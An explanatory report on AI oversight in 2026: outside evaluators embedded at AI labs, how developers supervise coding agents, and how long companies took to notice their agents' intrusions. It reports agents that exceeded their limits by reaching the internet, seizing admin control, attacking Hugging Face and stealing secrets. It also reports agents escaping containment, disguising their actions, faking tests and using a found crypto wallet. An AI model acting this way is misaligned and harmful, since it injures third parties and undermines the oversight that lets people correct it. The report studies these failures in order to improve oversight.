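On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

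Anthropic announced its first such team on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content.

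Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors. For the same reason, METR researchers outside the team can't see the team's work.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is set to test models, but that partnership is at an early stage.

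OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

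OpenAI decides what access each project needs. That access can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but critics think the terms are far too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

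That rule could create the same problem as the layers of management between Boeing's delegates and the FAA. An employee who has noticed a fault may stay silent if the company has to hear about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

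| Inspectors | Number | Employer | Who chooses them | What they can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | At least 2 per plant | NRC | NRC | Report it to the NRC, which can enforce its rules |
| FAA delegates at Boeing | About 1,500 | Boeing | Boeing | Refuse approval on the FAA's behalf |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | METR | Anthropic | Publish it, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6, for four months | Apollo Research | OpenAI | Publish it, and explain the limits of their access |

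### Independence and numbers

The METR team is more independent than Boeing's delegates were, since METR pays its members and can criticise Anthropic in public. In the past, METR has relied on donations and has declined payment from AI companies, though it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic also requires that its evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

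Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The NRC would presumably object too, given its rules on social events. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. These give METR the right to publish without a veto, which answers part of the criticism, but not the objection that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

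The small size of the teams is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell has an interest in more testing because his company sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his claim. If METR's six evaluators tried to watch the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform, each would be responsible for 5,000, so they can only inspect the systems that monitor the agents.

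Small teams can still find serious faults this way. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The two found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. Six person-weeks of expert work can therefore be well worth the money, though the result doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the researchers missed.

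Nobody has published a count of the people qualified to audit AI companies. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 members in total, an average of six each. If six AI companies each took in three teams of six, they would need 108 evaluators, almost a fifth of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2025 estimate. METR already works at both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both.

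### State audit laws and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit evaluators and can change the terms. A law can make such checks compulsory, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If developers hire and pay the auditors, as companies normally do for financial audits, an auditor who depends on repeat business will have a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, a state could assign the auditors or limit how long one firm can audit the same developer, much as the NRC limits how long a resident inspector stays at one plant.

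Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt with who may act as an auditor. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection gives companies a reason to submit to checks, but they might look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would at last give a rough count of auditors, although enrolling doesn't prove that someone can evaluate a frontier model.

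President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor may check only whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator tests the models or safeguards. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards meeting the accord, which seems to commit companies to less than Altman promised on 12 September.

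### Stable reactors and changing models

A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, so what an inspector learns about it remains useful for years. The NRC requires refresher training on the specific reactor technology only every three years. By contrast, the research organisation Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leading AI model was replaced after a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about 22 times between two refresher courses and about seven times between two annual audits.

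This exaggerates the difficulty for an evaluator at a single company, because a competitor's release can also change which model leads. An evaluator can also study practices that outlast a model, such as how the company controls access to its models, investigates incidents and decides on releases. But these practices can change quickly too. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while researchers from METR and Redwood examined it, so their findings cover the system only as it stood on or before 21 July. An annual audit would often describe safeguards that no longer exist, which is a good argument for keeping evaluators on site.

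The 737 MAX is closer to a new AI model than a reactor is, because it was a new version of an existing product. Its basic design dated from the 1960s, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. A new AI model can likewise keep its predecessor's name and most of the same safeguards, yet have capabilities those safeguards were not designed for. Evaluators who check only the changes the developer lists would depend on the developer to recognise which changes matter.

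### For and against delegation

The best argument for delegation is that the companies have the necessary expertise. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could, and aviation authorities around the world rely on manufacturers' employees for the same reason. The safety record also supports delegation, since American airlines had one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, while the practice was widespread. AI companies have an even greater advantage over governments, because they pay specialists far more and know about a new model months before anyone else.

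One argument against delegation is that delegates depend on the company for their salary, their promotion and often their information. The regulator may also lose the ability to judge their work. The international review team suspected that FAA engineers lacked the technical insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had not been involved enough. Bad delegates are also hard to remove. In one case, the FAA refused to renew a delegate's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns.

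Some of these problems come from the way the FAA delegated after 2005. A former Boeing engineer who was a delegate before and after the change told The Seattle Times that delegates under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. A regulator could restore that incentive by appointing delegates itself, giving them a direct contact at the agency and requiring them to report safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Employees of AI companies already do most of the testing of frontier models, but they answer only to their employer. Under the FAA's older system, some of them would also have a duty to the public, and the regulator would need far fewer officials than if it repeated their tests.

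## Software developers who supervise coding agents

Software development is a favourable case for human oversight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that agents do well at it because a program can verify their output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. Developers also know more about the technology than most people who use it, yet they read a shrinking share of the code their agents write.

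### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for fan-out, the number of machines or agents one person can supervise at once. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on robot swarms, Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003:

fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time

Unattended time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Attention time is how long the person then has to spend on it. If a coding agent can run for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of agents one developer can supervise, is (25 + 5) ÷ 5, which is 6. The developer spends five minutes with each agent in turn and finishes with the sixth after 30 minutes, just as the first needs attention again, so a seventh agent would have to wait.

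Measured values vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's experiments with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The paper on robot swarms cites a range of eight to twelve. But *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task with a robot that could plan for itself, and 1.66 with one that couldn't. By the formula, a fan-out of 1.66 means a single robot took up 60% of the person's time.

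### Why the real number is lower

The example of six agents assumes that the developer moves instantly from one to the next, that every agent keeps to the timetable, and that nothing goes wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Fan-out |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 |
| 2 minutes to pick up the thread after each switch | 4.6 |
| 20 minutes to pick up the thread | 2 |
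| Two rounds of corrections, with 5 more minutes of review each | 2.7 |
| The agent can safely run for only 3 minutes | 1.6 |
| The agent runs for 55 minutes and still needs 5 minutes of attention | 12 |
| The agent runs for 55 minutes and then needs 11 minutes of attention | 6 |

The 20-minute figure comes from Gloria Mark's research on interrupted work, which Danjou cites in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. It is probably too high for a quick approval, but even two minutes per switch reduces the number of agents a developer can supervise by more than one.

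Agents also finish at irregular times. In a standard queueing model, each agent works for an average of 25 minutes and then needs an average of 5 minutes of the developer's attention, with both times varying randomly. A developer with six agents is then idle for about a fifth of the day. Yet on average more than one agent is waiting for attention and only about four are working, because several sometimes finish together and at other times none do. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes the same trade-off in an experiment where one person guided four robots in parallel. This cut the longest possible working time for 20 tasks from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots waited about 15 seconds on average for human input and succeeded less often.

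Unpredictable failures are harder to account for because the formula requires a known unattended time. An agent that usually works well for 25 minutes may delete the wrong files after three, and a check at minute 25 would be too late. A developer who plans for the worst case can supervise only one or two agents.

The last two rows of the table show a difference between coding agents and robots. A robot that can work alone for longer frees its operator, but a coding agent that runs for longer usually leaves more code to read. If the developer reads all of it, the attention time grows in proportion to the unattended time and the formula reduces to:

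fan-out = 1 + reading speed ÷ writing speed

A developer who reads 400 lines of code an hour can supervise two agents that each write 400 lines an hour, if each agent waits while its code is read. If the agents write 2,000 lines an hour, the developer can supervise an average of 1.2 agents, however long they can run unattended. More reliable agents don't change this unless the developer responds by reading less of their code.

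Danjou, a chief executive, has between 5 and 20 agents running on a busy day, mostly for work other than coding. Each finishes within a couple of minutes and then needs a decision. Keeping 20 such agents busy would leave about six seconds per decision, and Danjou admits to approving sales emails without properly reading them. Osmani argues in *Your parallel Agent limit* that a developer's limit depends more on the work than on the number of agents. Two agents on new architectural problems can exhaust a developer faster than four on well-defined migrations.

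### What developers check, and when

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately.

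The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small. If so, the finding may not hold for today's agents, which work for longer. Anthropic, by contrast, found that experienced users monitor their agents actively, though it may be counting brief interruptions that these developers wouldn't call monitoring.

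Developers did most of their checking after the agent had written the code, and how thoroughly they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several said that code they hadn't written took longer to understand. Corrections add to the work because an agent asked to fix one fault may change other parts of the program, and the developer then has to review everything again.

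To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed the code or the agent's summary. On unfamiliar subjects, they simply trusted the agent, as one developer did when shipping a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because the systems are too fast and complex to follow completely, which seems fair. But each shortcut is weakest where a serious fault is most likely to be missed. Checking an agent's plan can't reveal whether the agent departed from it, and a developer who trusts the agent on unfamiliar subjects stops checking where its mistakes are hardest to spot. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents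 can make the same mistake.

Seventeen interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Also, twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

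The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Across the company, output per engineer reached roughly twice its earlier level in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

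Reviewers could not keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review grew to cover more pull requests than people did. Because the total also doubled, the number that no human reviewed rose almost sixfold, from 11 out of every 100 to 64 out of every 200.

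The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and so did the rates at which they reversed changes or fixed them after merging. This is the best evidence that less human review did no harm, at least in the months covered. However, developers reverse a change only after someone has noticed a fault, so the reversal rate doesn't reflect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify in two years. The company was also unusually well placed, with no limits on staff use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

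Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code passed faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's, but that those from four of the five agents attracted more comments on average. Reviewers evidently engage with some agents' work, though part of the extra discussion may reflect harder tasks.

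*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. The rate is far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say. But the paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

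More people now supervise agents through other agents. Anthropic reported that the share of sessions spent managing other agents rose from 10% to 22% in six months. That figure doesn't show how many agents each person managed or how much of the agents' work anyone read. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which people manage only by exception, and a later one in which they steer hundreds or thousands of agents, mostly started by Claude. Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that Anthropic has reached the earlier stage and is "pushing toward" the later one.

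### Agents in a biology laboratory

The research institute Data & Society has followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how the team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex repeatable tasks, like running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a file of results. Nobody watches the agents continuously, but the team examines the outputs and logs afterwards and asks whether a scientist would accept the method as well as the result.

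Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer inspection showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data or a flawed reference. A plot made from misaligned data can look normal, so someone who checks only the final output would accept it, and the error could end up in a scientific claim. A biologist can find the error only by reconstructing what the agent did, which takes time and a usable log.

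Passi and Singh warn that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because it encourages automation bias. The laboratory was set up to evaluate agents, so its staff have more time and reason to look for faults than most scientists would. Samir Passi also co-wrote the Microsoft interviews and, with Mitchell and Ghosh, a paper on how agent systems degrade human oversight, so agreement between these works is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

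### The port of Bun

Coding agents can produce code much faster than people can read it. One engineer supervised agents that ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. (Porting a program means making a new version of it, for instance in another programming language.) The original code had 535,496 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading it would take about 1,340 hours, or about 45 weeks for one person with 30 productive hours a week. Finishing in 11 days would take about 28 people. Reading the new version too would double the work if it is about as long.

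The project therefore relied mainly on tests. A test runs a piece of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Computers can run thousands of tests after every change, and a failure shows the agent where to try again. A port suits this method unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so developers can give both versions the same input and look for differences. For a new program, someone first has to decide what the correct result is. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product was meant to do.

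That guarantee is very hard to give. A program with 20 independent on-off settings has more than a million possible combinations, so 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them. Good testers choose the combinations most likely to fail, but they can only test situations they have thought of. A program can also give correct results and still be unsafe. *Trust, accountability and AI coding swarms* describes faults that can pass the tests, such as personal data written to a log file and code that lets an attacker insert commands into a database.

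Tests are also less trustworthy if the agent can influence them. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests and incomplete implementations among the faults researchers have found in AI output. An engineer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them. But even perfect tests don't give anyone an understanding of the new code, so an engineer who has to repair it quickly after a failure may be reading it for the first time.

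Programmers also miss faults when they read code, and few would stay attentive through half a million lines. For a port, a strong set of tests plus careful reading of the security-critical parts would probably find more faults than one exhausted person reading everything. At 400 lines an hour, reading 5% of the original would take about 67 hours, which is too much for one person in 11 days but easy for two.

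### Why checking becomes scarce

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al., 2026) explains the same pattern with two costs. The cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of having a person verify the result rises because feedback on complex work takes longer to arrive and the experts who can judge it are scarce. The paper argues that chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because people could check the results with almost no effort.

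Catalini and co-authors predict that companies will respond to expensive checking by using agents' work unchecked, and that hidden risks will accumulate. In an invented example, an agent does a task for $1, an expert charges $40 to check it, and one result in 100 contains a fault that would cost the company $1,000. The expected loss is $10 per task, so the company saves $30 by not checking. If the same fault also does $9,000 of damage to customers, the total expected loss is $100 per task, which is more than the check costs. But the company will pay for the check only if a law, a contract or its reputation makes it bear the customers' losses.

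The $1 for the agent's work doesn't affect that comparison, but cheap agent work increases the number of tasks that need checking. Checking a thousand tasks a day would require $40,000 of expert time, and if every company wants the same experts, their rates rise and even more tasks go unchecked. Similarly, in the company He and colleagues studied, human review covered a smaller share of the work as output grew.

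The argument holds only if checking continues to take a lot of human effort. Tests already make some kinds of code easy to check, and automated monitors could do the same for other work. A company that trusts a monitor still needs an expert to find out what the monitor misses, but one expert can do that for a monitor that covers thousands of tasks.

### Proposals to limit swarms

Davenport has proposed a ban on large swarms of agents, arguing that a person can follow fewer than about ten. The research on robots supports roughly that limit under good conditions, but ten is too many for agents that need close attention. A cap would be drastic for the largest users. If each person could supervise at most nine agents, the 30,000 that Anthropic runs at a time would need 3,334 supervisors on duty and, by the staffing formula, about 18,700 employees.

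Such a ban would limit the number of agents, which is a poor measure of danger. It would forbid 20 agents that correct spelling mistakes but allow two that redesign a bank's payment system. A company could also evade it by replacing ten agents with one that works ten times as fast, which would be no easier to follow. A regulator would need to define what counts as one agent, which is difficult when agents start other agents for part of a task.

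The reply to Davenport is that people should check outcomes instead of following every action. Managers already supervise employees this way, and Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that many techniques for supervising people will also work for agents. Approving actions one by one can also miss harm, because a hundred harmless-looking commands can add up to a damaging result. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail, people ask the wrong question about why* points out that users grant permission for single operations, while the consequences build up in the overall outcome.

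Checking outcomes works well when there is a good test of the result and time to undo a mistake. It does not work well for irreversible actions such as payments, because the harm can be done before anyone checks. A sensible rule would let agents work freely on code that is not yet in use but require approval before any irreversible action. The number of approvals agents request would then matter more than the number of agents.

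Developers could also limit how much code their agents write. Willison (2026) quotes a recommendation to cap each day's output at what the developer can review. A developer who reviews 400 lines an hour for six hours could cover 2,400 lines, about a twentieth of the daily pace of the Bun port. Willison agrees that developers need more discipline about speed, but he is not convinced by the further advice to write the most important parts by hand. A strict cap would give up most of the speed that makes agents attractive, so a company is unlikely to adopt one unless its competitors do too.

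Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting work according to how well people understand it. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a model. If they failed, development of that piece would stop until they understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release software.

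This system would allow a large swarm if its supervisors could explain what it had built. The audits could also lead supervisors to check more between visits, since a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But Bodkin and colleagues have not yet shown that the audits work, and a developer who can explain a program's design may still have missed a fault in it.

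## How long developers took to notice their agents' intrusions in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies entered computer systems without permission, and their developers often took weeks or months to notice. In the largest case, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although some staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the attack.

Hiring more reviewers won't fix every delay in dealing with an agent's intrusion. It helps mainly when a record of the intrusion exists but nobody reads it. It helps less when the system kept no record, when an alarm goes off but nobody acts on it, or when staff know about the intrusion but don't tell the people affected.

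### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended them to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble started during earlier training runs. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which they turned into a message board over time. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw forbidden internet access. The report doesn't name the team or say whom it told.

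On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic made the service unavailable. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The managers in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

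Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A larger team would probably not have changed the decision of 27 June, because responders had already found the right evidence. In fairness to them, a hacking test produces suspicious traffic even when it goes as planned. They needed a rule on when to stop a test and a reliable way to tell their managers what they knew, much as Boeing's delegates needed a way to raise their concerns with the FAA.

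### Nine days to identify the attackers

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, an alert about a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own infrastructure, led the company to its agents. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, by which time agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.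 OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

No monitor at OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the attack might not have been discovered until Hugging Face followed up the server address. This was partly because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs, and did not monitor every task in which a model used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

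This account of what the staff knew comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research independently studied the agents' behaviour, but their work did not cover the company's handling of the incident.

### Reading 70,000 messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

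Reading 70,000 items at 30 seconds each would take one person about 583 hours, or more than 19 weeks at 30 productive hours a week. The investigation had three people on site for six days. If they had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per item and no time for the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' work. They therefore left much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", and spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

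Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from around 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company chose a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The messages arrived at an average of about 550 an hour, so five people on duty could have read them all as they came in, which requires 28 employees by the staffing formula. Reading a small sample would have been enough to notice the attack. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the items on the board related to it, so five items picked at random would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of those. The agents wrote in dense abbreviations, and a reader might have needed several minutes to understand one message. But the volume doesn't explain the delay,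 since apparently nobody was reading the board.

Reviewers also need records they can trust. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

### Delays in other cases

| Case | Start | When the developer noticed | When it reported the case | Likely cause of the delay |
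|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | Alarms not acted on, gaps in monitoring |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September to the government | Unread records, then late reporting |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | October or later | Unread records |
| German wiki | Unclear | Weeks before it became public, according to staff | After a news report | Late reporting |
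| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| Meta's internal agent | March | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later made the intrusion public. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The company took 44 to 74 days to notice, depending on the day in August, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. By then it was reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack, so the evidence had probably gone unread since June.

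Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) provides better evidence of unread records. It covers four other incidents from June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something. The model had considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission, so anyone who read that record would have seen the problem. In another, a model downloaded hospital data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. A second model graded the work but did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour and marked some of the answers correct.

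Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks about the German wiki where agents had run a message board, and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters had published it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied pressure, but this does not fully address the claim about executives. The company has not said when it learned of the case. According to SiliconANGLE, it had treated the agents' behaviour as a research question rather than a security incident, so the usual process for informing outsiders did not apply.

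After agents uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites, OpenAI could not notify those users because it had removed the link between images and accounts to protect privacy, Sözcü reports. Keeping more records would help investigators in such cases but would weaken users' privacy.

Less is known about the other two companies. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest break-in was in April, three to four months before the disclosure, but it is unclear how long Anthropic took to notice or whether its staff had missed an alarm. An internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours in March. That figure measures how long the data was exposed, so it isn't directly comparable with the three days that the UK's AI Security Institute took to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions in July. It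 also doesn't show what alerted Meta or how quickly the company informed anyone.

More cases will probably emerge. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, a review it expected to take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). If only a millionth of that data were English text, reading it would take more than 350 people a year. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unknown to the public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

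### Pausing agents to add monitoring

A developer that can't check all its agents can run fewer of them while its staff catch up or improve their tools.

OpenAI had already given a limited group of employees access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Monitoring their use revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. In a post of 20 July, OpenAI said it had paused access, written new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model's safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. IT Brief UK reports that the new monitor follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the session if the model seems to be evading an instruction. OpenAI published the post on the same day that it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which it had not watched as closely.

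After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. These were reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in such training or in an evaluation. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

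Under this rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, if the alert had counted as serious enough. But agents can do a lot in an hour. During the July attack, they shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, so an alarm would have had to come while they were still preparing. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents had been active on the board for days, but the company was testing the monitor against an attack it had already studied. The work being monitored needs about 20% more computing power, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

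In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### The September pause and its end

OpenAI's new safeguards did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the monitor detected the escape. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

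OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause with those incidents, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI itself links it to the escape. Condon quotes OpenAI's condition for resuming, which was that it be "confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

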